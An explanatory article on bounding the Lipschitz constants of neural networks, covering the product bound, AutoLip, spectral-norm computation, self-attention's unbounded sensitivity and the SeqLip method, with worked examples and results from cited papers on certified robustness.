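# Lipschitz constant bounds for neural networks: the product bound, SeqLip, LipSDP and why the results are often loose

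## What a Lipschitz constant guarantees about a network's output

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. For a neural network, it measures worst-case sensitivity. If an image changes by a small amount, the network's scores can change by at most L times that amount. The idea is much older than deep learning, but interest in computing the constant for networks grew after researchers found adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get them wrong.

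Most defences against such inputs are judged by experiment. Researchers train the network, attack it and report how often the attack fails. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) points to the poor record of this approach. For instance, soon after the machine-learning conference ICLR announced its accepted papers for 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported that many of the defences among them did not protect networks adequately. With an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, one can instead prove that no perturbation shorter than some radius will change the network's answer for a given image, so even a better attack would fail within that radius.

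Lipschitz constants are also useful in control, an application that *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) lists alongside robustness. When a trained network controls a machine in a feedback loop, its Lipschitz constant bounds the controller's gain, the factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. A tight bound can help certify that the loop is stable, whereas a loose one may fail to certify a loop that is stable.

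### Networks, Jacobians and the constant

A feed-forward network alternates between affine maps and a fixed nonlinear function. With three layers it is

f(x) = W3·φ(W2·φ(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the W's are weight matrices, the b's are bias vectors, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate (each neuron) separately. Deeper networks continue the pattern. The most common activation is ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. In a classifier the output vector holds one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, but softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the analysis can stop before it.

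In symbols, L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

with ‖·‖ the Euclidean norm unless another is named. A single affine map is the easy case. The bias cancels in the difference, which leaves W·(x − y), and the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, also known as its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. So the Lipschitz constant of an affine map is the spectral norm of its matrix, and standard linear algebra computes it.

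For a whole network the slope varies from place to place. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, i.e. the linear map that best approximates f near x. By the chain rule, the three-layer network above has

J(x) = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

where D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices of activation slopes, the derivatives of the activation function at the values that the neurons receive when the input is x. With ReLU each slope is 1 (the neuron is on) or 0 (it is off). Within a region where the on/off pattern does not change, J does not change either, so a ReLU network is linear piece by piece.

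The Lipschitz constant L equals the supremum of ‖J(x)‖, the norm of the network's Jacobian, over all allowed inputs. L cannot be smaller, because a tiny step from any x in the direction that J(x) stretches most moves the output by ‖J(x)‖ times the length of the step, up to an error that vanishes as the step shrinks. L cannot be larger, because the total change in the output between x and y is the integral of the small changes along the straight line joining them, and each small change is at most the supremum times the length of its step. The line has to stay inside the set of allowed inputs, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) requires this set to be convex. The whole input space is convex, and so is a ball around one image.

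This argument has a gap because ReLU has a kink at zero, where the Jacobian does not exist. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, close the gap with Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero. The supremum then runs over the points where J exists. If a straight line lies along a kink, one can shift it by an arbitrarily small amount, and the bound extends to the original line by continuity.

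Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, handle kinks with the generalised Jacobian, which is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of Jacobians at smooth points approaching the kink. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest of them, so the kinks don't increase the supremum. Software can still return the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Maximising over PyTorch's slopes would give a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of 1. They also prove that the weight settings for which this problem can occur have volume zero.

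### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives class c the highest score at an input x, and let the margin m be that score minus the highest score of any other class. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score vector by some vector d, whose length is at most L·‖δ‖ by the Lipschitz condition. The prediction can change only if the score of some other class j increases by at least m relative to the score of c.

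How much can the gap close if d has length R? Lowering score c by the whole of R closes it by R. Splitting the movement works better: lower score c by R/√2 and raise score j by R/√2. The squares of the two movements still add up to R², so the length of d is still R, but the gap has closed by 2R/√2, which is √2·R. No other split does better. A change of class therefore needs √2·L·‖δ‖ to reach m, and every perturbation with

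‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L)

leaves the prediction as it was. The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove it by this maximisation. Fazlyab and colleagues get the same number from geometry: in the space of scores, the ties between classes c and j form a flat surface, and the distance from the score vector to that surface is the difference of the two scores divided by √2.

The factor √2 applies to the Euclidean norm. For a general p-norm on both inputs and outputs, Luo and colleagues give the factor as 2^(1−1/p). It is 1 for p = 1 and rises to 2 for the maximum norm, under which both scores can change by the full L·‖δ‖ at once.

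The certified radius is inversely proportional to L, so using an upper bound in place of L shrinks the radius by the same factor by which the bound exceeds L. With a margin of 4 and a constant of 20, the certified radius is 0.141. If the best available bound is 40, the radius falls to 0.071, and a bound ten times too large reduces it by 90%.

Bounding the difference of two scores directly sometimes gives a slightly larger radius, because the √2 allows for one score falling as much as the other rises, a change the network may be unable to produce. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the two scores, and let L_sub be the Lipschitz constant of everything before that matrix. The difference of the scores then has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_sub·‖w_c − w_j‖. Dividing the difference by this bound gives a value for each rival class, and the smallest is a valid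 radius without the √2. It is at least as large as the radius from the general formula with L replaced by L_sub times the spectral norm of the last matrix, because ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 times that norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this pairwise version in their experiments.

### Network A

A very small example makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Network A has two inputs, two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

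f(x) = ReLU(2·x1) + 2·ReLU(x2)

The network's weight matrices are W1 = diag(2, 1) and W2 = [1, 2]. It has a single output, so its Jacobian is a row of two numbers, and the spectral norm is the length of that row. The two hidden units have four possible on/off patterns.

| Inputs | Jacobian | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both positive | [2, 2] | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| only x1 positive | [2, 0] | 2 |
| only x2 positive | [0, 2] | 2 |
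| both negative | [0, 0] | 0 |

The true Lipschitz constant of network A is therefore 2√2, about 2.83.

Suppose the decision is whether f is above 3, and the input is (1, 1), where f = 4. The decision flips if f falls by 1. The √2 drops out of the formula because a single output is compared with a fixed threshold, so the safe distance is 1/2.83 = 0.354. This distance is exact in this example, because the point (0.75, 0.75) is 0.354 away from (1, 1) and f equals 3 there.

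Now suppose we know only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, 4.47, which is the product of the two layers' spectral norms. The certified distance becomes 1/4.47 = 0.224. This is still valid, since no shorter perturbation flips the decision, but it is more than a third shorter than the real safe distance.

### Which errors are safe

Underestimating L is much worse than overestimating it, because it can certify a distance that isn't safe. Suppose we estimate L by computing the Jacobian at a few test inputs that each activate only one of the two neurons. The largest norm we find is 2, which gives a supposedly safe distance of 1/2 around (1, 1). But the point (0.7, 0.7) is only 0.424 away, and f is 2.8 there, below the threshold.

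The largest Jacobian norm at a set of tested inputs is a sampled lower bound on the true constant, which can be much larger. In two dimensions, a few random points would soon land in the steep quadrant, but a network with thousands of neurons has far more on/off patterns than anyone can sample, and the steepest one may occupy a tiny part of the input space. CLEVER, a method that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, samples gradient norms near an input and fits an extreme-value distribution to them to estimate the maximum. The estimate may well be close to the true maximum, but Luo and colleagues and Fazlyab and colleagues both object that it is not a formal certificate. Sampled lower bounds are also useful for checking proven upper bounds. The true constant lies between the two, so the ratio of the upper bound to the sampled value limits how loose the upper bound can be.

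The global constant covers all inputs, but a guarantee about one image depends only on the slopes near that image. The local Lipschitz constant is defined like the global one, except that both inputs must lie in a given region, such as a ball around the image. It is never larger than the global constant. For example, network A has f = 2 at (1, −1). If the decision is "f above 1", the output can fall by 1 before the decision changes, and the global constant certifies a distance of 0.354. Within a ball of radius 0.5 around this point, however, x2 stays negative and its neuron stays off, so the local constant is 2 and the certified distance is 0.5. This distance is again exact, because f falls to 1 at (0.5, −1).

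A local constant, however, certifies nothing outside its own region. If that region is a ball of radius r, the certified radius is the smaller of r and the value from the margin formula, so one has to choose r before knowing whether it is a good size. A local constant must also be computed anew for every image, while one global constant serves all of them. Feed-forward ReLU networks always have a finite global constant, but some architectures have only local ones. Luo and colleagues note, from earlier work by Kim and colleagues, that the standard dot-product self-attention in transformers, the architecture behind large language models, has no finite global constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

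Tsuzuku and colleagues order these quantities so that each is at most the next. Leaving aside the √2, they are the margin divided by an upper bound, the margin divided by the global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Each inequality can be loose, including the last. Even an exact local constant may certify less than the real safe distance, because the steepest slope in the ball may not lie on the way to the nearest point where the class changes, or may not affect the two scores that matter there.

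A four-line table was enough to find the true constant for network A. But each additional neuron can double the number of patterns, and Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. For networks of ordinary size, the practical aim is therefore an upper bound that is not too far above the true constant.

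## Multiplying the norms of the layers

The simplest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. It follows from the chain-rule formula for the Jacobian, J(x) = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1 with three layers. For any two matrices, ‖A·B‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖, because B stretches a vector by at most ‖B‖ and A then stretches the result by at most ‖A‖. This property, submultiplicativity, gives

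‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W3‖·‖D2‖·‖W2‖·‖D1‖·‖W1‖.

The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. The entries of D1 and D2 are activation slopes between 0 and 1, so both norms are at most 1. Only these two matrices depend on x, and without them the bound is the same for every input:

L ≤ ‖W3‖·‖W2‖·‖W1‖.

This is the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux credit its first use on neural networks to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), one of the first papers on adversarial examples. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Pintore and Després show that it holds for any p-norm and call it the "worst bound" because it is the loosest of those they compare. It also requires the least computation, since it needs only one norm per layer.

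For network A the norms are ‖W1‖ = 2 and ‖W2‖ = √5, so the product bound is 2·√5 ≈ 4.47, which is 58% above the true constant of 2.83. The bound is loose because no input direction is stretched by the full norm of both matrices. The first matrix, diag(2, 1), stretches by 2 only along the x1 axis. The second, [1, 2], stretches by √5 only along the direction (1, 2), and it multiplies the output of the first neuron by 1.

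### When the bound is exact

A matrix's top input direction is the unit vector it stretches most, and its top output direction is the direction of the stretched vector. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the product bound equals the true constant only if every activation layer maps the top output direction of the weight matrix before it onto the top input direction of the one after it.

Activation layers can do little to make the two directions coincide. A diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1 never lengthens a vector, and it preserves the length only if the slope is 1 at every coordinate where the vector is non-zero, which leaves the vector unchanged. So for the product bound to be exact in a ReLU network, the two directions must already coincide, up to sign, and a single input must activate all the neurons involved, in every layer. In network A the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 2)/√5.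 If W2 were [2, 0], they would coincide and the product bound, 2·2 = 4, would be exact.

There is no particular reason for training to align the directions, and the overestimates multiply with depth. If each of the nine activation layers in a ten-layer network added the same factor of 1.58 as in network A, the bound would be about 62 times too large. SeqLip removes part of this excess by treating neighbouring layers in pairs.

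### AutoLip: the same idea on any computation graph

Many networks are more complex than a simple chain of layers, for example because they have branches that split and rejoin. Scaman and Virmaux generalise the product bound to these networks with an algorithm called AutoLip, which works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that deep-learning libraries use to compute derivatives.

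Let θ0 be the input x, and let θk = gk(θ0, …, θk−1) be the result of operation k, with the last result, θK, as the network's output. AutoLip sets L0 = 1 and then goes forward through the graph, computing

Lk = Σ max‖∂i gk‖·Li, summed over all i from 0 to k−1.

Here ∂i gk is the derivative of operation k with respect to the earlier result θi, and the maximum runs over all values that the earlier results might take, whether or not any input produces them together. The final value LK is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The sum comes from the chain rule, which adds the contributions of all incoming branches, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. (The algorithm as printed starts the sum at i = 1. This must be a slip, since it would leave out the input and return zero for every function.)

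AutoLip returns the product bound for a plain feed-forward network whose activations have a maximum slope of 1, such as ReLU or tanh. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so each sigmoid layer can contribute a factor of 1/4.

Scaman and Virmaux work through the example ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω·sin x|, where ω is a positive constant. The first term contributes 1/2 to the bound. In the second, x/2 contributes 1/2 and ω·sin x contributes ω, and the absolute value does not increase the bound. The total, 1 + ω, is exact because the slopes of all the terms add up at large x where cos x = −1.

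AutoLip's bound can also be very loose on a simple function, because adding norms ignores signs. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which AutoLip gives a bound of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The same loss affects residual blocks, which compute x + g(x) and so add a layer's input to its output. The addition has derivative 1 with respect to each branch. The direct branch carries L0 = 1 and the other carries the bound for g, so AutoLip gives

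L ≤ 1 + L(g).

A residual block x + g(x) has the Lipschitz bound 1 + L(g), where L(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. The bound is exact for g(x) = x/2, where the block multiplies its input by 1.5. For g(x) = −x/2 the bound is still 1.5, but the block halves its input, so its true constant is 0.5. The bound is never below 1, even when the two branches cancel. The bounds multiply across a chain of residual blocks, so ten blocks with L(g) = 1 have a bound of 2^10 = 1,024.

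### Computing a spectral norm

The product bound needs the largest singular value of each weight matrix M. This is usually estimated with the power method, which starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces it with MᵀM·v and rescales it to length 1. Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate. ‖M·v‖ then approximates that value.

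A convolution is a linear map too, but its matrix is usually too large to write down. With 64 channels of 56 × 56 pixels going in and coming out, it would have about 40 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Scaman and Virmaux avoid forming it. For an affine layer f(x) = M·x + b, they define

g(x) = ½·‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) = ½·‖M·x‖², whose gradient is MᵀM·x. The power method needs this product, and automatic differentiation computes it by running the layer forward and then backward.

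The spectral norm is the maximum of ‖M·v‖ over all unit vectors v, so the value at any particular v is at most the norm. The power method therefore approaches the norm from below, and stopping it early gives only a lower bound. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* that some earlier work ran a single iteration to save time. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together, and in one of their comparisons the power method had not converged after 2,000 iterations.

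A product of estimates that are too low may still exceed the true constant because the product bound is loose, but this isn't guaranteed. In network A, if the power method on W1 starts at (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the top input direction, the vector stays on that axis and the estimate stays at 1 instead of 2. The product is then 1·√5 ≈ 2.24, which is below the true constant of 2.83 and so isn't a valid upper bound. A random start will almost never be exactly perpendicular, but it can be close enough to make the estimate from a short run misleading.

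### Upper bounds on each norm

Delattre and colleagues replace the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from M0 = M and repeatedly forms M(k+1) = MkᵀMk, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the 2^k-th root of the Frobenius norm of Mk is an upper bound on ‖M‖ for every k. The two methods compare as follows on the first matrix of network A, whose norm is 2, with the power method starting from (1, 1).

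| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration is least accurate when all of a matrix's singular values are equal. Even then, with 512 singular values, ten iterations bring the bound to within about 0.3% of the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm with no iterations is a much looser bound. On the networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), it overestimates each hidden layer's spectral norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over the layers by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

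Unlike the power method, Gram iteration works on the matrix itself, so convolutions need special treatment. If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), a Fourier transform splits the huge matrix into many small blocks, one per spatial frequency, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on every block and take the largest result. Most convolutional networks pad with zeros instead, so the Fourier argument fails. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) handles this case by convolving the filter with itself in each round, and proves that the result is again an upper bound.

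Software can compute the bound incorrectly even when the formula is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in a certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses the power method. They took a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes cancel, so the true constant stays essentially the same, but a bug in the rescaling step made the software compute a value that was far too small. The certifier classed 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust to perturbations of length 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

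Their own certifier uses Gram iteration in exact rational arithmetic, tracks truncation error, and has a machine-checked proof in the program verifier Dafny. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The extra rigour barely reduces the number of images certified. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the certifier handled 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, against 95.76% for the unverified software. But it is much slower, and took tens of hours for the input layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Murray later ran the same iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with a proven allowance for rounding, and cut the norm computation for that network to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant checks the theory behind this version, but not its Python code.

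Murray also shows that exact norms aren't enough to make a certificate sound, because the deployed network rounds. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as executed isn't Lipschitz. In ordinarily trained networks, the effect was too small to matter at the usual radii. But Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, which leaves the product bound unchanged. The Dafny certifier still approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, a search found an image within that distance that the network classified differently.

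The remedy is to require a larger margin that allows for the worst rounding error anywhere in the ball. On five of the six networks Murray tested, this lowered the share of certified inputs by about six percentage points or less, but on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%.

### Why standard self-attention has no finite factor

The product bound needs a finite constant for every layer, which the standard self-attention layer of a transformer doesn't have. This layer takes a sequence of vectors and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them, after some learned linear maps. The weights depend on the dot products between the vectors. If each vector is a single number, output i is

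fi = Σj Pij·xj, with Pij proportional to exp(a·xi·xj),

where a is a learned constant and the weights Pij sum to 1 for each i.

When a = 1 and the three inputs are 0, t and −t, all the dot products involving the first input are zero, so it gives each input a weight of 1/3. A small increase in the first input shifts weight from −t towards t, and the further apart these are, the more the average moves. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first input is 1/3 + 2t²/3. It is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it has no upper limit.

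*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, for input vectors of any dimension and in every p-norm. When one input is zero, an entry of the Jacobian grows with the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit. AutoLip also fails to give a finite bound, because both factors of the product in attention depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The largest partial derivative of the product is therefore infinite.

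One solution is to change the attention layer. Kim and colleagues replace its dot products with negative squared distances and use the same learned matrix for both vectors in each comparison. They prove a finite bound for this "L2 attention" that grows with the sequence length N roughly as √N·log N in the Euclidean norm. The change seems to do little harm to accuracy, at least on a small task. In character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate, the standard transformer reached a test loss of 1.017 at best and failed to train beyond ten layers, while the L2 version reached 1.008 with twelve.

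The alternative is to keep standard attention and restrict its inputs to a bounded region, where the Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on the region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n inputs from such a region the constant is at most a fixed multiple of √n, and that this growth rate is tight for sequences of reasonable length. For very long sequences they give a bound that doesn't depend on n. But as Kim and colleagues point out, the region containing each attention layer's inputs in a deep transformer depends on the weights of all earlier layers. One therefore has to bound the range of every layer's output first, and overestimating those ranges increases the constants in the product.

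## SeqLip: treating each pair of neighbouring layers together

Scaman and Virmaux introduced SeqLip alongside AutoLip. SeqLip tightens the product bound by computing how much two neighbouring matrices and the activation layer between them can together stretch a vector. It applies to networks that are a plain chain of layers and use activations with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU and tanh.

### From the Jacobian to pairs of layers

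In the three-layer Jacobian J(x) = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1, the activation slopes in D1 and D2 depend on x in a complicated way, since the second layer's slopes depend on what comes out of the first. SeqLip ignores this dependence and lets every slope take any value in [0,1], independently of the others. The combinations that real inputs produce are all among the permitted ones, so

L ≤ max ‖W3·D2·W2·D1·W1‖, over all D1 and D2 with entries in [0,1].

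The right-hand side is the free-slope maximum. It can exceed L because some combinations of slopes may not occur for any input, but it no longer depends on x.

Only slopes of exactly 0 or 1 need checking to find this maximum. If one slope varies while the others stay fixed, the matrix changes linearly and its norm is a convex function of that slope. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so each slope in turn can move to 0 or 1 without lowering the norm. The search is therefore finite, but it is too large for most networks. A ten-layer network with 20 neurons in each of its nine hidden layers has 2^180 combinations of slopes, or about 10^54.

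SeqLip makes the search manageable by splitting it into one small search per activation layer. The split relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as W = U·Σ·Vᵀ. Here Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values, largest first. The columns of V are the corresponding input directions, and the columns of U are the output directions. U and V are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths. With this decomposition the Jacobian becomes

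J = U3·Σ3·V3ᵀ·D2·U2·Σ2·V2ᵀ·D1·U1·Σ1·V1ᵀ.

The outermost matrices, U3 and V1ᵀ, don't affect the norm and can go. The middle matrix W2 borders on both activation layers, so SeqLip gives each of them half of it: it writes Σ2 as Σ2^½·Σ2^½, where Σ2^½ holds the square roots of the singular values, and cuts between the two. Since the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms,

L ≤ max ‖Σ3·V3ᵀ·D2·U2·Σ2^½‖ · max ‖Σ2^½·V2ᵀ·D1·U1·Σ1‖.

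The first maximum runs over D2 alone and the second over D1 alone. A deeper network works the same way. SeqLip halves every inner matrix, keeps the first and last whole, and so obtains K−1 factors for K weight matrices. (In the general formula as printed, the slope vector inside the norm carries the wrong index. It should be the one that belongs to the activation layer between the two matrices.)

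SeqLip is never worse than the product bound. The norm of Σ2^½ is √‖W2‖ and multiplying by the slopes never lengthens a vector, so the two factors are at most ‖W3‖·√‖W2‖ and √‖W2‖·‖W1‖, whose product is the product bound. The search is also much smaller, because the ten-layer network above now needs nine searches over 2^20 patterns each, about 9.4 million patterns in total.

### Network A, and what a second hidden layer costs

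With one hidden layer there is no inner matrix to halve. The only factor is the maximum of ‖Σ2·V2ᵀ·D1·U1·Σ1‖, which equals the maximum of ‖W2·D1·W1‖, so exact SeqLip returns the free-slope maximum itself. In network A, with slopes d1 and d2,

W2·D1·W1 = [2·d1, 2·d2].

The norm is largest, at 2√2 ≈ 2.83, when both slopes are 1. The input (1, 1) switches both neurons on, so 2√2 is also the true Lipschitz constant, which the product bound overestimates by 58%.

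With a second hidden layer, SeqLip can overestimate the constant again, though by less than the product bound. Suppose we insert the matrix diag(4, 1), followed by two more ReLU neurons, between the two layers of network A. For positive inputs the Jacobian is now [8, 2], whose norm of 8.25 is the true constant. The product bound is 2·4·√5 ≈ 17.89. SeqLip splits the new matrix into two factors of diag(2, 1), one for each pair. The first pair gives diag(2, 1)·diag(2, 1) = diag(4, 1), with norm 4, and the second gives [1, 2]·diag(2, 1) = [2, 2], with norm 2.83. Their product is 11.31, which is 37% too high. As with the product bound, the excess comes from misalignment. The first pair stretches most along the x1 axis and the second along the diagonal (1, 1), so no vector gets the full stretch from both.

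The middle matrix can also be split unequally. In this example, the bound falls to 2·√20 ≈ 8.94 if all of diag(4, 1) goes to the second pair, and goes back up to 17.89 if all of it goes to the first. The equal split is a neutral choice. Since every split gives an upper bound, one could compute several and keep the smallest result.

### How much SeqLip can gain

Two properties of the weights determine the improvement over the product bound. One is how well the slopes can align neighbouring matrices. Let u be the top output direction of layer k's matrix, let v be the top input direction of the next matrix, and define the alignment m as the largest value of |Σi σi·ui·vi| when each slope σi may be anything in [0,1]. The other is the ratio r of a matrix's second singular value to its first. Writing r and r′ for the ratios of the two matrices, Scaman and Virmaux prove that SeqLip is at most the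 product bound multiplied, for each activation layer, by

√((1 − r − r′)·m² + r + r′ + r·r′).

The proof uses the matrix V′ᵀ·D·U, whose entries measure how much of each output direction of one matrix reaches each input direction of the next. The top-left entry pairs the two top directions and is at most m in size. Since D never lengthens a vector, the squared entries in the first row sum to at most 1, as do those in the first column. If the top-left entry equals m, the other squared entries in that row sum to at most 1 − m², and the same holds for the column. Multiplying by the singular values shrinks these two remainders by the factors r′ and r, and shrinks the squared norm of the block outside the first row and column to at most r·r′. Adding the four contributions gives the expression under the root.

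The ratios are not squared because each inner matrix contributes only the square roots of its singular values. The first and last matrices contribute their full singular values, so the proof also works with r² for those two. For Network A, r = 1/2 for the first matrix, r′ = 0 for the second (a single row has only one singular value) and m² = 1/5. The theorem as stated gives 3.46, while the version with r² gives exactly 2.83.

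If the second singular values are negligible, the factor is the alignment m, which is the larger of the sum of the positive products ui·vi and the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. Even for two random directions in a space of many dimensions, m can be substantial. Such directions are nearly perpendicular because their positive and negative products almost cancel, but the slopes can prevent this cancellation by switching off every neuron with a negative product, which leaves only the positive ones.

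Scaman and Virmaux show that for two independent random directions this number tends to 1/π ≈ 0.32 as the number of neurons n grows. To draw a random direction u, take a vector of n independent standard normal numbers Ui and divide it by its length. Do the same with Vi for v. The sum of the positive products is then

[(1/n)·Σ max(Ui·Vi, 0)] / [√((1/n)·Σ Ui²)·√((1/n)·Σ Vi²)].

By the law of large numbers, each average tends to its expected value. Both averages in the denominator tend to 1. The numerator averages the products Ui·Vi, with the negative ones counted as zero. Each product is positive half the time and its sign is independent of its size, so this average tends to ½·E|U|·E|V|. The expected absolute value of a standard normal number is √(2/π), which makes the limit ½·(2/π) = 1/π. The negative products have the same distribution in absolute value, so using them instead gives a limit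 of the same size.

Under these assumptions, each activation layer divides the bound by π. A network with K weight matrices has K−1 activation layers, so SeqLip improves on the product bound by a factor of π^(K−1), which is about 97 for five matrices. To test this, Scaman and Virmaux built networks with 100 neurons per layer from random orthogonal matrices, setting the first singular value of each weight matrix to 1 and the others to r. When r was small, the SeqLip bound fell with depth as predicted.

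They call this the best improvement one can hope for, but both assumptions favour the method. Suppose the alignment is 1/π but the second singular value is a tenth of the first in both matrices. The theorem then guarantees a factor of 0.54 per activation layer instead of 0.32. At three tenths the factor is 0.85, and above about 0.41 the theorem guarantees no improvement, though SeqLip may still do better. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, as Luo and colleagues note, because the singular vectors of a real network's layers depend on one another. It is possible for m to be smaller than 1/π, and it is zero if the two directions involve different neurons. But a trained network would then make no use of the neurons that carry its strongest signal, and it is hard to see why training would produce that.

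### Finding the worst slopes

For each pair, SeqLip still has to find the 0/1 pattern that gives the largest norm. A computer can try every pattern if the layer has up to about 20 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns. Computing the exact maximum is NP-hard even for a single pair, so no efficient method is known that works in general.

For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which starts from some set of slopes and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases the norm fastest. They call this version Greedy SeqLip. The trouble is that a convex function on a cube can have many corners from which every small step leads downhill, and ascent stops at whichever of them it reaches. Take the one-input function

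f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x),

whose slope is 3 for positive x and −2 for negative x. Its true constant is 3, and the free-slope problem is to maximise |3·σ1 − 2·σ2|. Ascent from σ1 = 0.2 and σ2 = 0.6 moves towards σ1 = 0 and σ2 = 1, where it stops and returns 2. That is below the true constant.

The ascent seems to work well on small layers. Greedy SeqLip came within 1% of the exact value whenever exhaustive search was possible, and within 0.01% in the experiments with 20 neurons per layer. However, the method is intended for large layers, which these checks don't cover.

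The singular value decomposition is also slow to compute for large layers, as a conference reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's paper objected. For these layers, Scaman and Virmaux keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix, which they can find by repeating the power method. This too can only lower the result, because discarding singular values deletes rows and columns from the matrix whose norm SeqLip maximises, which can't increase its norm. One could use the 201st singular value to bound the discarded part and add that bound to the result, but the uncertainty from gradient ascent would remain.

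For these reasons, the figures for large networks are estimates and can't support a certificate. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that the greedy algorithm may return less than the Lipschitz constant. Only the shortcuts for large networks lose the guarantee, since every step in the derivation is a valid inequality when the search is exhaustive and the decompositions are complete. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), a paper on faster semidefinite bounds, is therefore too harsh on SeqLip in general when it leaves the method out of its comparisons on the grounds that it is not a true upper bound.

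### Small networks checked by grid search

Measuring how much of the excess SeqLip removes requires a network whose true constant is known, so Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer on 15,000 points from a randomly generated smooth function. In two dimensions, a fine grid covers the input space well enough for the largest Jacobian norm on the grid to be close to the true constant. The last two columns divide each bound by that norm.

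| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid | SeqLip ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 45.3 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |

SeqLip is tighter than the product bound at every depth, by a factor of 1.5 with four layers and 7.8 with ten. But its remaining overestimate grows much faster than this advantage, because the SeqLip bound rises more than a hundredfold between four and ten layers while the true constant less than triples.

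The improvement is also far below the ideal factor of π per activation layer, averaging between 1.15 and 1.26. For ten layers, the ideal total improvement would be a factor of nearly 30,000, which is impossible here because it would put the bound far below the true constant. Misaligned top directions therefore explain only part of the excess. The rest comes from cutting the network into pairs and from slope combinations that no input produces, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

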